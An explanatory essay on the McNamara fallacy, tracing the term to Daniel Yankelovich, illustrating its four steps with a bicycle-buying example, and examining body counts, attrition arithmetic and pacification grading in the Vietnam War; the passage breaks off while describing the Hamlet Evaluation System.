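# The McNamara fallacy: ignoring what cannot be measured

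## What the McNamara fallacy is and where the name comes from

The McNamara fallacy, also called the quantitative fallacy, is the error of basing decisions on what is easy to measure and treating whatever cannot be measured as unimportant or nonexistent. It is named after Robert McNamara, the United States Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968. The usual example is the Vietnam War, in which American commanders reported progress by counting enemy dead. Doctors, teachers and managers now use the phrase too. O'Mahony (2017) applies it to hospital mortality figures, targets in Britain's National Health Service and quality assurance.

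An indicator is a number that stands for something a decision maker cares about, as an exam mark stands for learning. An omitted value is something that matters to the outcome but has no indicator in the decision. Every decision leaves something out, so an omitted value becomes a problem only when people draw the wrong conclusion from its lack of an indicator.

### Robert McNamara

McNamara (1916–2009) taught accounting at Harvard before he joined Statistical Control, an office of the US Army Air Forces, during the Second World War. Its officers counted aircraft, crews and spare parts so that commanders could decide where to send them. (Welcome to the Jungle's *Ever heard of the "McNamara Fallacy"?* describes this work as statistical process control, but that is a factory method for catching defects.) In 1946 he and nine fellow officers joined the Ford Motor Company, where people called them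 the Whiz Kids. Henry Ford II had hired them to install modern planning and management control, which centred on measurement, according to the management newsletter Chaco Canyon. McNamara became president of the company in late 1960 and left five weeks later to join John F. Kennedy's cabinet.

*The Outsider*, an article in Invention & Technology, describes McNamara coming to work at Ford one Monday with a new model laid out on a sheet of paper. The sheet gave the car's length, weight, cost, investment level and price, but nothing about how it should look or feel. Yet he seems to have had a clear idea of what a car was for. The same article credits him with caring about safety, fuel economy and basic utility when other car men cared about chrome and horsepower. Lee Iacocca, who worked under him as a young man, recalls that McNamara wanted small cars.

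### A speech about marketing

Daniel Yankelovich (1924–2017), an American opinion researcher who founded a marketing research firm in 1958, introduced the phrase "McNamara fallacy" in a speech called "The New Odds". He gave it on 15 October 1971 at a marketing conference of the Sales Executives Club of New York. The trade magazine *Sales Management* printed his argument on 15 November 1971 under the title "Interpreting the New Life Styles".

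People often date the idea to 1972 instead. Stavrow's blog post *The McNamara Fallacy* credits the best-known passage to *Corporate Priorities*, a Yankelovich text of that year. But the passage appears almost word for word in both 1971 versions of the speech, so the speech came first. Business academics soon cited Yankelovich's work for the club. *Role Conflict* (Nason and Armstrong, 1972) cites a speech he gave there, very likely this one, for a poll result. The share of the public confident that business balances profit with service had fallen from an average of 56 per cent in the years through 1969 to 29 per cent in 1970.

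Writers also disagree about what Yankelovich had in mind. Some say he was explaining the American defeat in Vietnam, others that he was describing Ford. The dates count against the first reading, since American troops were still fighting in October 1971 and Saigon did not fall until 1975. The second fits the example in the magazine article, which *The McNamara Fallacy*, an illustrated newsletter post by Jono, retells. Yankelovich had done research for Ford in McNamara's time, on both the demographics of car buyers and what small cars meant to people. As Ford assessed the research, it dropped the findings about meaning and kept the demographic figures, which mattered less. This account comes from Yankelovich himself, who had reason to be unhappy with how Ford treated his work.

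Yankelovich's speech went beyond Ford. He spoke of a method celebrated "in business and in government" and warned of a threat to many parts of American life, including marketing. An audience in 1971 would almost certainly have thought of the Pentagon. It seems most likely that he named the fallacy after a way of managing he had watched at Ford and that the war later made the name famous. He did not mean it as an insult, and called McNamara "a brilliant and dedicated man". The management writer Charles Handy brought the phrase to a wider public in *The Empty Raincoat* (1994). Kelleher (2021), in *‘McNamara's’ and Other Fallacies in Dentistry*, describes this but dates the book ten years too early.

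### The four steps

Yankelovich described the fallacy as a slide in four steps. Jono relays a cycling writer's example, the weight of a bicycle, which can illustrate all four. Suppose a buyer is choosing between an 8-kilogram bicycle and a 10-kilogram one, and also cares how each will handle on a wet corner.

In the first step, the buyer measures what is easy to measure by weighing both bicycles. This step is sound because weight matters, and Yankelovich had no objection to it.

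At the second step the buyer disregards what is hard to measure or gives it an arbitrary number. The comparison sheet may have a column for weight but none for handling, or the buyer may give both bicycles 5 out of 10 for handling without having ridden either. Equal invented scores have no effect on the choice, although the sheet now appears to include handling. Unequal invented scores are worse, because they can reverse the choice for no reason. Yankelovich called this step "artificial and misleading".

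At the third step, which Yankelovich called "blindness", the buyer presumes that handling is unimportant. The buyer reasons that if handling made much difference, the catalogue would print a figure for it.

At the fourth step, the buyer says that weight and tyre width are real but handling does not exist, and that riders who notice it are imagining things. Yankelovich called this step "suicide".

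The second step already settles the purchase, because the lighter bicycle wins when the comparison has no column for handling. At the third step the buyer comes to believe that handling doesn't matter, and at the fourth that it doesn't exist. These beliefs make the decision harder to reopen. A buyer who thinks handling is a superstition won't listen to a friend who has ridden both bicycles, while one who left it out for lack of time will.

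In logic, a fallacy is an error of reasoning, and only part of the slide qualifies. Measuring what is easy to measure is a habit of attention. So is leaving handling off the sheet, because the buyer has claimed nothing false and may just be in a hurry. The American Academy of Actuaries' *On Management and Measurement* retells an old joke about a man who looks for his phone under a lamppost because the light is there, though he knows he dropped it in the field across the street. He is wasting his time, but he has no false belief about where the phone is.

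Inventing a score is already an error, because it presents as a finding something that nobody has found. It also doesn't follow that something is unimportant because it is hard to measure. Ease of measurement depends on the instruments people have, while importance to a rider depends on the rider and the road. Nor does an empty column show that handling doesn't exist, since the column would be empty whether handling was imaginary or real but unmeasurable. It would count as evidence against handling only if someone had looked with an instrument that would have found it.

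Later definitions stop at different steps. Chaco Canyon describes the fallacy as the idea that managers can steer an organisation by numerical measurements alone, which turns the second step into a general principle. O'Mahony's summary, "if it cannot be measured, it is not important", states the third. Yankelovich's own one-sentence definition is broader than either. He says that people who face a problem full of intangibles measure only the easy parts, either because the other parts are difficult to measure or because they assume those parts are unimportant or unreal. The name therefore covers both an omission and a belief. A historian can establish the omission from the papers on which someone based a decision, but establishing the belief takes evidence of what that person thought.

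### Two statements from before the speech

Yankelovich supplied the name, but others had already published the idea. In *Historians' Fallacies* (1970), the American historian David Hackett Fischer listed a "quantitative fallacy" among the mistakes his colleagues make in judging which facts are significant. He defined it as the belief that "the facts which count best count most", and was thinking of scholars who choose what to write about by what they can tabulate. He also described the opposite mistake, the "antinomian fallacy", which is the belief that the facts which count best count least. Knowing about both helps avoid overcorrection. For example, a bicycle's handling is not more important than its weight just because it is harder to measure.

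The second statement came from a dispute about criminal trials. In 1970, Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley had proposed that jurors could use Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to weigh statistical testimony. In their example, a palm print on a murder weapon resembles the defendant's, and one person in a thousand has such a print. A juror who put the chance of guilt at 25 per cent before hearing this would start with odds of 1 to 3. If an innocent defendant's print would match only by that one-in-a-thousand coincidence, the evidence multiplies the odds by a thousand, which raises the chance of guilt to about 99.7 per cent.

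Laurence Tribe, a law professor at Harvard, replied in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971). He pointed out that one in a thousand is only the chance that a stranger's print would match. An innocent defendant might have handled the knife for ordinary reasons, or somebody might have framed him. If, for illustration, there was a 5 per cent chance of his print reaching the knife in one of those ways, the multiplier would fall from a thousand to about twenty, and the chance of guilt to about 87 per cent. But nobody can testify to how often people are framed, so jurors hear 99.7 per cent. Tribe called this "the dwarfing of soft variables" and summed up the attitude behind it as "If you can't count it, it doesn't exist". He also expected numerical evidence to shift a trial's focus from intent to identity, because statistics are available only for identity.

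Tribe did not test his argument experimentally, and experiments contradict part of it. In *Can Jurors Understand Probabilistic Evidence?* (1991), David Kaye and Jonathan Koehler reviewed studies of mock jurors and found that people tended to give statistical evidence less weight than Bayes' theorem would. The arithmetic of the palm print is still correct, and anyone who accepts the figure of 99.7 per cent has implicitly assumed that there was no chance of a frame-up.

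### Goodhart's law and surrogation

Two other errors with numbers are often called the McNamara fallacy. Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. Jono gives the popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If a magazine started ranking bicycles by weight, for example, manufacturers might respond by thinning the rims and shipping the bicycles without pedals. The published weights would still be accurate, but a low weight would no longer indicate a good bicycle. This can happen only if somebody reacts to the indicator, whereas the buyer with no column for handling commits the McNamara fallacy even when every manufacturer is honest.

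Surrogation happens when a person using a number comes to treat it as if it were the thing it stands for. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler studied it among managers in their paper on pay and business strategy, *Lost in Translation* (2012). For example, a cyclist who wants a bicycle that is quick and pleasant to ride may start by using low weight as a clue, then come to treat "lighter" as meaning "better". The cyclist has stopped thinking about what low weight was a clue to, without ever considering handling and dismissing it.

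The three errors have different remedies. Adding a column to the sheet may fix an omitted value. If manufacturers are chasing a magazine's ranking, though, another column gives them a second thing to chase, so it may work better to lower the reward for a high rank or keep the test secret. The remedy for surrogation is to keep asking what the number is for. All three errors can occur together, as they may have done with the body count in Vietnam.

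### Three senses of "unmeasured"

Whether more measurement would help depends on why the number is missing. The two versions of Yankelovich's four steps differ on this in the second step. In the speech, the decision maker disregards what can't be *easily* measured. The magazine version, as Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* transcribes it, omits "easily", so the decision maker disregards whatever can't be measured at all. A third possibility is that nobody has tried to take the measurement yet.

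Most buyers have no measurement of how often a given bicycle breaks down because no one has kept a log, but anyone could start one. Much that once seemed intangible also turned out to be measurable. The American Academy of Actuaries gives the example of accounting, which began with countable cash, then added accruals, which reflect timing, and later included intangibles.

A bicycle's handling is hard to measure. A manufacturer could ask forty riders to try several bicycles without knowing the makes, then average their ratings. This would be slow and the ratings would vary, but they would still be informative. Yankelovich's four steps do not condemn measurement itself. He earned his living by measuring attitudes, and in a 2000 interview he recalled Senator Moynihan deploring the lack of social indicators to go with the economic ones, a complaint that too little was being measured.

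People disagree about whether anything important is impossible to measure even in principle. Douglas Hubbard, a consultant and the author of *How to Measure Anything*, argues that nothing a decision maker needs to worry about is. Analytics' *Explaining 'How to Measure Anything'* (2014) sets out the argument that everything that matters has observable consequences, that observing them reduces uncertainty, and that even imperfect information has a value one can calculate. On this view, "you can't measure that" nearly always means that nobody has thought hard enough about what would look different if the thing were present.

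That is good advice for breakdowns and handling, but it is less convincing for something like attachment. Suppose one of the two bicycles belonged to the buyer's late father. The buyer's attachment would show in how often they ride it, so counting the rides would be some guide to it. But that does not mean the attachment has a size that can be compared with 2 kilograms.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), offered a test for such cases. Suppose the buyer finds neither bicycle better than the other. If the two were worth exactly the same, taking £10 off the price of the new one would settle the choice. For many people it would not. In that case neither bicycle is better, but they are not equal either, and no two numbers can be related in that way. Hubbard's side can reply that perhaps the buyer is only unsure, by more than £10, what the old bicycle is worth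 to them. The two sides disagree about whether that figure exists at all, and no amount of data on bicycles will settle the question. If Raz is right about a particular case, filling in the column repeats the second step of the fallacy by putting an arbitrary number where a judgement should be.

### When leaving something out is reasonable

Sometimes a decision maker can ignore the unmeasured and lose nothing, and a line of algebra shows when. Let *m* be the worth to the buyer of whatever the buyer has counted, and *u* the worth of whatever the buyer has not. Bicycle A is the better choice than B when

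(*m*<sub>A</sub> − *m*<sub>B</sub>) + (*u*<sub>A</sub> − *u*<sub>B</sub>) > 0.

The second bracket is zero when the omitted value is the same under every option. If the two bicycles have the same frame design, tyres and brakes, and differ in weight only because of their saddles and pedals, handling does not affect the comparison, however much it matters to the rider.

The omitted value *u* can also change with the measured value *m*. If *u* changes by *b* for every unit of *m*, the whole expression becomes (1 + *b*)(*m*<sub>A</sub> − *m*<sub>B</sub>), and ranking by *m* alone is correct as long as *b* is greater than −1. Handling can therefore get somewhat worse as bicycles get lighter without changing the ranking. But if each kilogram saved is worth 1 point to the buyer and handling worsens by 1.5 points, a bicycle that is 2 kilograms lighter gains 2 points and loses 3, so it is the wrong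 one to buy.

In a looser case, the buyer has reason to think that the difference in handling is small compared with the difference in weight. This is the conclusion of the third step, but it isn't fallacious here because the buyer has some evidence for it.

These excuses hold for a particular set of options and can fail when the options change. Light bicycles may handle well as long as manufacturers lighten them with care, but stop handling well once a ranking by weight rewards careless manufacturers. The excuses also require some knowledge of the omitted value. A buyer who says that the two bicycles handle alike must have ridden them or asked someone who has, and so can justify leaving handling off the sheet only after considering it.

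## The body count in the Vietnam War

A general in France in the summer of 1944 could judge how the war was going by looking at a map. *No Sure Victory*, Daddis's (2009) dissertation on how the US Army measured its progress in Vietnam, lists the indicators available to Allied commanders in Normandy: the number of troops ashore, the territory they held, the planned lines they had crossed, and the number of Germans they had killed, wounded or captured. When the advance slowed in July, they counted hedgerows. These indicators were consistent with one another, because an army that was taking ground and killing Germans was getting closer to Berlin.

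The American ground troops who arrived in South Vietnam in 1965 had no front line to push forward. They were there to protect the Saigon government from regular units of the North Vietnamese Army and from the Viet Cong, southern communist forces who recruited from the villages. Taking a hill was little evidence of progress if the enemy could return once the battalion had left. In an interview with OUPblog, Daddis said that a war without front lines lacks "visible yardsticks" of progress.

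Eighteen American and three South Vietnamese infantry battalions fought in Operation Attleboro, near the Cambodian border, in the autumn of 1966. Aircraft dropped 12,000 tons of ordnance, and on one day the artillery fired more than 14,000 rounds. On 6 November the Americans reported 170 enemy casualties, with one of their own men killed and 23 wounded. William DePuy, the general in charge, was extremely satisfied. Daddis uses the operation as an example of how briefly such gains lasted.

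Washington always set other goals besides killing enemy troops. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk told General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, to raise the share of the population living in secure areas and deny more base areas to the Viet Cong. He was also to pacify priority districts, which meant securing them and winning their people over to the government, and to wear down enemy forces as fast as they could put men into the field. Westmoreland treated these goals as a sequence, starting with wearing down enemy forces.

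HistoryNet's *In the war's biggest operation, Westmoreland won his 'big unit' campaign* describes how Westmoreland had watched large Viet Cong units almost wipe out the village pacification programme in 1964 and 1965. He concluded that pacification would keep failing until he destroyed those units or drove them away from the population. Once he had decided to fight them first, enemy dead became the obvious thing to count.

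### The crossover point

Attrition is a strategy of killing or capturing enemy soldiers faster than they can be replaced. The moment at which losses exceed replacements is the crossover point. If *E* is the number of enemy soldiers in South Vietnam at the start of a week, the number at the end of it is

*E* + (*R* + *I*) − (*K* + *C* + *D*),

where *R* is the number of new recruits in the South, *I* the number of infiltrators from the North, and *K*, *C* and *D* the numbers killed, captured and defected. The enemy force shrinks once the second bracket is larger than the first.

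The idea suited the way Washington already described the war. In *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, McNamara had told the president that the Viet Cong were winning largely because the ratio of guerrilla to anti-guerrilla forces was unfavourable. Sending more Americans and killing more Viet Cong would both improve that ratio.

On 27 April 1967 Westmoreland told Lyndon Johnson that the enemy had 285,000 men in the South and that American forces had apparently reached the crossover point the month before, except in the two northernmost provinces. This was a large exception because those provinces lay next to North Vietnam. The conversation appears in *U.S. Ground Strategy and Force Deployments*, part of the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the war that McNamara commissioned in 1967. Westmoreland wanted more troops, and said the war could go on for five years with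 470,000 Americans, three with 565,000, or two with 665,000. Johnson asked whether the enemy could add divisions too, and if so, "where does it all end?"

The president had found a weakness in the equation, which was that the other side decided *R* and *I*. *In Retrospect*, McNamara's memoir with VanDeMark, recounts a memorandum of January 1966 in which McNamara predicted that the communists would respond to American deployments with heavier recruitment and more infiltration. He and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought the enemy could increase its combat battalions by half within the year.

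That spring, the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office, which compared the costs and results of military plans for McNamara, projected weekly enemy losses for the force already approved, for the smallest increase Westmoreland said he needed, and for the larger increase he preferred. The office, run by the economist Alain Enthoven, started from an intelligence estimate that the enemy could replace 3,265 men a week indefinitely. It made each projection twice, once with the loss rate of early 1967, which was a peak, and once with the average for 1966. The third and fourth columns below come from subtraction and division, using Westmoreland's figure of 285,000.

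| US troops in South Vietnam | Weekly enemy losses at the 1967 peak rate | Losses minus 3,265 replacements | Time to eliminate 285,000 men | Weekly enemy losses at the 1966 average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 483,000 (approved) | 3,188 | −77 | never | 2,121 |
| 559,000 (minimum request) | 3,404 | 139 | about 39 years | 2,265 |
| 676,000 (preferred request) | 3,696 | 431 | about 13 years | 2,460 |

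At the 1966 rate, no force on the list reached the crossover point. At the peak rate, the approved force narrowly missed it, and the largest force would have needed more than a decade to eliminate 285,000 men. To do that in Westmoreland's two years, the enemy's net loss would have had to be about 2,740 men a week, more than six times the best figure in the table.

Westmoreland didn't expect to kill every enemy soldier. He was counting on the enemy's will breaking or the Viet Cong organisation collapsing, and said that otherwise the war could last for years. The equation has no term for will. He could use it to work out whether the enemy force was shrinking, but not how much shrinkage Hanoi would tolerate.

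The result is also very sensitive to error, because the surplus is a small difference between two large numbers. If half of the 3,696 weekly losses were counted dead and that count was a fifth too high, the true number of dead would be 1,540 rather than 1,848. The surplus would then fall from 431 to 123, and the thirteen years would become about 45. Robert Komer, the White House aide who worked on pacification, suspected at the start of 1967 that the crossover had arrived. By April he "flatly" questioned the estimates of enemy strength that any such claim depended on.

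### Who starts the fight

Westmoreland assumed that more American troops would kill more enemy soldiers. Weekly enemy losses in ground fighting equal the number of fights multiplied by the average loss in each. American firepower could raise the average loss, but if the enemy could choose when to fight, he could reduce the number of fights. For example, an army that loses 50 men in each of 40 fights a week loses 2,000. If better artillery doubles the loss per fight to 100, the army can keep its weekly losses at 2,000 by fighting 20 times.

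DePuy had said in an October 1965 briefing that the more often search and destroy operations succeeded, the less often the Viet Cong would stand and fight. In a memorandum of 4 May 1967, Systems Analysis complained to McNamara that the command had not considered this in its planning.

The office tested it by sorting 56 firefights from 1966, each involving at least a platoon and documented in a reliable, detailed account, by how they began. The enemy attacked American troops as they landed in 7 of them, attacked a defended American position in 17, and ambushed or surrounded a moving unit in 13. In another 7, Americans walked into fortified positions they hadn't known about. The enemy therefore had the advantage of surprise in 44 of the 56. American commanders knew roughly where the enemy was and how strong he was in only 3 cases, and laid an ambush in 5. The last 4 were chance encounters.

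The sample is small, and fights recorded in detail may not be typical. But an army study of a different set of battles found that the enemy had started 88 per cent of them. Total losses also fit this pattern, since between the first and last quarters of 1966 American forces grew by 23 per cent and enemy losses by only 13 per cent. Systems Analysis concluded that the enemy could probably hold his losses to about 2,000 a week whatever the Americans did, well below the 3,265 he could replace.

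Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, an essay on what he calls the body count myth, notes that artillery and bombing produced more of the counted dead than small infantry patrols did. The enemy could choose when to ambush a platoon but not when a bomber would find his camp, so he probably had less control over his losses than the 56 firefights suggest. The events of 1968 still support the office's main point. That year the communists launched the Tet offensive against South Vietnam's cities, and American estimates put their losses at a rate of about 350,000 a year, roughly twice what the intelligence agencies had thought they could replace. Losses passed the crossover point because Hanoi chose to attack, and the war went on until 1975.

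Hanoi's commanders had an attrition theory too. According to HistoryNet, General Thanh, who commanded the communist forces in the South, believed that Westmoreland's costly battles would make the United States give up. In a memorandum of 1 May 1967, Enthoven similarly suspected that the enemy would keep its losses low enough to sustain but high enough to tempt Washington into sending more men until the American public rejected the war.

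### From the patrol to headquarters

A body count began with soldiers looking over the ground after a fight, often under threat and in poor light. The senior man radioed a number to his company, which sent it up through battalion, brigade and division to Westmoreland's headquarters in Saigon. Each level added up the numbers sent by the level below.

Soldiers could miscount the enemy dead because many Viet Cong wore no uniform, and a dead man in a rice field might be a guerrilla or a farmer. Robert Gard, a retired general, said in Ken Burns and Lynn Novick's television series on the war that when the body count is the measure of success, people tend to count every body as an enemy soldier. Two units that had fired on the same position could also each report the same dead. Senior officers had little to check these numbers against, and Systems Analysis found the line commanders' written reports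 generally vague and incomplete.

No one at these levels had much reason to correct a number downwards. Askonas explains that field commanders usually held their posts for six or twelve months, and that their superiors judged them on what they achieved in that time. Building a road or earning a district's trust took longer, so a successor would get the credit. A commander could raise his body count within weeks by sending out more patrols, counting generously, or both. This pressure inflated reports and changed what units did.

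This is an example of Goodhart's law, since the army judged officers by figures that they produced themselves. Askonas suggests that the figures would have stayed useful if headquarters had somehow collected them in secret.

Frank Jones of the US Army War College describes a 1974 survey by Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had become a political scientist. Kinnard sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, and promised them anonymity. About 111 of them (64 per cent) completed it. Of these, 61 per cent said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55 per cent called the kill ratio, the number of enemy dead for each allied death, a misleading way to estimate progress.

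Generals who had grown bitter about the war may have been more willing to reply to the survey. But even if all 62 who didn't reply had thought the counts honest, about two in five of the 173 would still have called them often inflated. Generals also had little to gain by saying so, since the false reports had come from their own subordinates or peers. However, the answers don't show how much the counts were inflated, because a general would have given the same reply whether the counts were often 5 per cent too high or often doubled.

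History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* reprints several of the generals' written comments. One general wrote that many commanders had sent false reports to avoid losing their posts, and another shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies. The article also describes what Kinnard saw in May 1969, when he took over the artillery of II Field Force, a corps-sized command. He asked how his staff chose the targets that they said came from intelligence. A lieutenant showed Kinnard how he picked points on the map at random, within the areas where the rules allowed firing at night. Askonas regards the assessments of artillery and bombing as more controlled than those of patrols, but Kinnard's story is a reason to doubt that this was true everywhere.

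The pressure did not work on everyone. The journalist Thomas Ricks quotes Frederick Weyand, who commanded the 25th Infantry Division, as saying that he didn't know his division's body count and "didn't care a hell of a lot".

### Operation Speedy Express

Major General Julian Ewell cared a great deal about the body count. From December 1968 to May 1969, his 9th Infantry Division carried out Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta, a heavily populated farming region. The division claimed 10,899 enemy dead and 2,579 captured, but it collected only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 dead.

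The division explained the gap between kills and captured weapons by pointing to kills at night and from helicopters, where nobody gathered up the weapons, and to guerrillas who carried none. Both must have happened, but they make the count harder to believe, because a helicopter crew shooting at unarmed people in the dark could not have known which of them were guerrillas.

According to The Nation's *The Pentagon Book Club*, American advisers in the delta accused the division in 1969 of driving up its body count by killing civilians with helicopter gunships and artillery. A soldier from the division who had seen the killing also came forward. In 1971 two *Newsweek* reporters, Kevin Buckley and Alex Shimkin, spent months investigating, and an American official told them that as many as 5,000 of the dead had been noncombatants. *Newsweek* printed a heavily shortened version of their story.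 The army then prepared a secret report, whose writers could not determine an exact number but thought there was a fairly solid case for between 5,000 and 7,000 civilian casualties.

The army's estimate of civilian casualties may include the wounded. If all of these people died and the division counted every one of them, they made up between 46 and 64 per cent of its body count. Some deaths may never have been counted, since nobody may have been there to report a family killed by a shell at night. The army made its estimate more than two years after the event, but it had good reason to prefer a lower figure.

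Creighton Abrams, who had replaced Westmoreland in 1968, publicly praised Ewell's performance during the operation, then promoted him and gave him command of II Field Force, where Kinnard served under him. According to The Nation, Abrams learned of the reports of mass killing in 1969 and discussed further reports with the Secretary of the Army in 1970. Askonas writes that the officials in charge of pacification were furious because the operation had undone years of their work.

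As the algebra in the previous section shows, ranking options by a measured value alone goes wrong when the omitted value falls by more than the measured one rises. Killing guerrillas helped the American cause, but so did the goodwill of the delta's farmers. The more freely Ewell's men fired, the more guerrillas they killed and the more goodwill they lost. His reports tracked only the killing, and any dead farmer included in them counted as a gain.

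### What headquarters and the Pentagon knew

Historians have disputed the common account that American generals in Vietnam looked only at body counts. Daddis wrote his dissertation to correct what he called an inaccurate simplification, that the army "simply used 'body counts'". Askonas, who relies on the book that came out of it, reports that the American command collected more than 180 metrics, covering friendly and enemy activity, the training of South Vietnamese troops, and popular opinion. It also scored the security of individual hamlets. Computers in Saigon processed the data day and night. In *No Sure Victory*, a review of the book, Crane (2012) mentions 14,000 pounds of reports a day.

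Askonas also defends the totals. He writes that, judging by what is now known of North Vietnamese losses, the American estimates don't seem to have been off by more than 15 or 20 per cent. He doesn't show the calculation. He also draws on Daddis for most of his detail, so the two are not independent sources.

His claim and Kinnard's survey can both be right, because errors in a total may cancel out. Suppose a headquarters reports 100 dead, of whom 30 are farmers or men counted twice, and misses 25 soldiers who died unseen in the jungle or later of their wounds. The true number of dead soldiers is 95, so the report is only about 5 per cent too high. That is accurate enough to judge roughly how hard the enemy has been hit, but it was not accurate enough for the crossover calculation, where a modest error removes most of the surplus. The total also doesn't show that some of the dead were farmers.

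McNamara's memoranda to the president also covered things he had not measured, which fits badly with the caricature of him. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, dated 14 October 1966, he estimated that the enemy was losing more than 60,000 men a year and called this the one thing demonstrably going America's way. But he saw no sign of a break in enemy morale and thought the enemy could more than replace the dead. He judged the United States no better off, and perhaps worse, in the "important war" for the complicity of the people. He listed, without figures, what rural people believed: that the government's forces would leave and the Viet Cong would stay, that the Viet Cong would punish anyone who cooperated, and that officials were corrupt, indifferent and beholden to the local rich.

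Based on this assessment, McNamara advised Johnson to stop the build-up at 470,000 men and not to increase the bombing. He expected progress in pacification to do more than anything else to persuade the enemy to negotiate. On 19 May 1967 he wrote to Johnson again, saying that the big war between the regular armies was going well but that there seemed to be no attractive course of action. Peter Osnos, an editor on McNamara's memoir, calls that memorandum McNamara's first written break with the president.

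Enthoven's memorandum of 1 May counts just as much against blaming the analysts. He argued that the United States was up against nationalism, the strongest political current in the world. He described a race between American public opinion, which was moving towards rejecting the war, and South Vietnam's progress towards becoming a nation that could stand by itself. He thought more troops would speed up the first and slow down the second, and he put no number on either.

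The attrition calculations came after that, as a rebuttal. Westmoreland's request for up to 200,000 more men rested on "no known calculations", according to the office's paper on his minimum request, and nobody had quantified its goals, such as impeding infiltration and driving the enemy into the hinterlands. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith argued that the war had suffered from too little analysis rather than too much.

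The analysts were defending their own office, and their work sometimes showed the habit they criticised. In one paper, they discussed Operation Fairfax, in which three American battalions worked with South Vietnamese troops to secure the countryside near Saigon. They cited the low number of Viet Cong killed, fewer than one a day per battalion, as evidence that the operation was going poorly. But Fairfax was meant to make people safe, and there might be very few Viet Cong to kill in a quiet district. The analysts also noted that local people were waiting to see whether the Viet Cong had left for good, which was better evidence of progress.

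McNamara also resisted figures that challenged an optimistic view of the war. Ricks describes a State Department report from October 1963 whose title described unfavourable trends in the war's statistics. McNamara sent Rusk a note offering to let the matter drop if the department promised to issue no more military appraisals without the Joint Chiefs' approval.

By 1967 McNamara's pessimism carried less weight. Johnson had begun to overrule him, according to *McNamara in Crisis, 1966–1968*, and he left office in February 1968. The Pentagon's historians titled their account of the summer 1967 decision on Westmoreland's request for more troops "Slightly More of the Same". In his year-end assessment, written a month before the Tet offensive began and quoted in a later volume of the Pentagon Papers, Westmoreland reported that the enemy had lost control of large sectors of the population.

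### Lansdale's x-factor

According to a well-known story, McNamara showed Edward Lansdale a list in the early 1960s of the things he meant to count to follow the war. Lansdale was an Air Force officer who had worked with the CIA and had advised the governments of the Philippines and South Vietnam on fighting insurgents in the 1950s. He told McNamara that the list left out the most important thing, an x-factor, by which he meant the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara pencilled it in, then rubbed it out and said that since he couldn't measure it, it couldn't be important.

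The story comes from Lansdale, who told it long afterwards, and no record from the time seems to support it. He was hardly a neutral witness, since he believed that politics decided wars like this one, and the Pentagon had mostly kept him away from Vietnam policy in McNamara's first years there. Retellings also differ in their details. The closing remark deserves the least trust, because it is so close to Yankelovich's third step that someone may have reworded it to match.

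The rest of the story is believable, because American officers in Vietnam did struggle with the question that Lansdale is supposed to have raised. Crane quotes one who wished that people's ears would light up when the Americans had won their hearts or minds. But even if McNamara did erase the x-factor in 1962, he was taking it into account by October 1966, when he described the beliefs of rural people in a memorandum to the president. That memorandum is much better evidence than the story of what he thought, at least by then.

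### Omission, Goodhart's law and a wrong theory

One way to divide the blame is to imagine correcting each error separately and ask what would have changed.

If every patrol had counted honestly, far fewer farmers in the delta would have died, since much of the killing there came from the reward for a high count. But the war would probably have gone much the same way, because the table above shows attrition failing even with the inflated official figures for enemy losses. Goodhart's law explains much of the cruelty and dishonesty, but little of the defeat.

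Senior leaders knew about the feelings of rural Vietnamese. McNamara described them in 1966, and Ricks quotes a study by army officers, commissioned by the army's chief of staff, which concluded in March of that year that the war "has to be won from the ground up". The build-up continued regardless. Field commanders did ignore the feelings of people in their districts, because attending to them did nothing for an officer's next promotion. Because the army's incentives encouraged this omission, it could persist even among officers who knew that the villagers mattered.

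The third error was the belief that American troops could control the rate of enemy losses and that Hanoi would give in when the losses grew high enough. Westmoreland's attrition case for another 200,000 men depended on this belief. This error did the most to lose the war, and would have done so even if every body count had been accurate.

The best case for applying the name "McNamara fallacy" to the whole war is that the theory behind the body count failed because it left out something unmeasured, Hanoi's will. This is partly right, but nobody seems to have dismissed Hanoi's will for lack of a number. Westmoreland named it to Johnson as one of the things that would decide how long the war lasted, and he assumed that enough deaths would break it. DePuy admitted decades later that the Americans hadn't known how stubborn the North Vietnamese government was. They could have asked the French.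 Ricks reports that the French defence attaché in Saigon, a veteran of France's own war there, had only one American visitor in eighteen months who wanted to learn from that war.

More measurement helped on one point. The count from the 56 firefights took little effort, but nobody at headquarters had thought to make it. It fit on a single page and showed that the size of the American force had little effect on enemy losses. McNamara found the figures persuasive, though mostly because they supported what he already believed, and he asked Enthoven for more detail.

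## The Hamlet Evaluation System in Vietnam

In January 1967, at McNamara's request, the American mission in Saigon began the Hamlet Evaluation System, which graded each month how far the government had pacified each hamlet in South Vietnam. (A hamlet was a cluster of houses, and a village usually contained several.) The resulting number came close to Lansdale's x-factor, which McNamara may or may not have erased earlier. *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968* (Travis, 1990) pairs the system with the estimates of enemy strength, because officials used the system to track pacification and the estimates to track attrition.

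The body count left out the goodwill of the delta's farmers, while the Hamlet Evaluation System risked the other error in Yankelovich's second step, which is giving an arbitrary number to something that can't easily be measured. The system used a long questionnaire, a panel of officers and a mainframe computer to produce its scores, but they could still have been arbitrary.

### Letter grades

A district adviser was an American officer who worked alongside the South Vietnamese official in charge of the district. Each month he graded every hamlet there from A, the most secure, to E, the least. The grades covered both security, including guerrilla attacks and the hamlet's defences, and development, including schools, clinics and public works.

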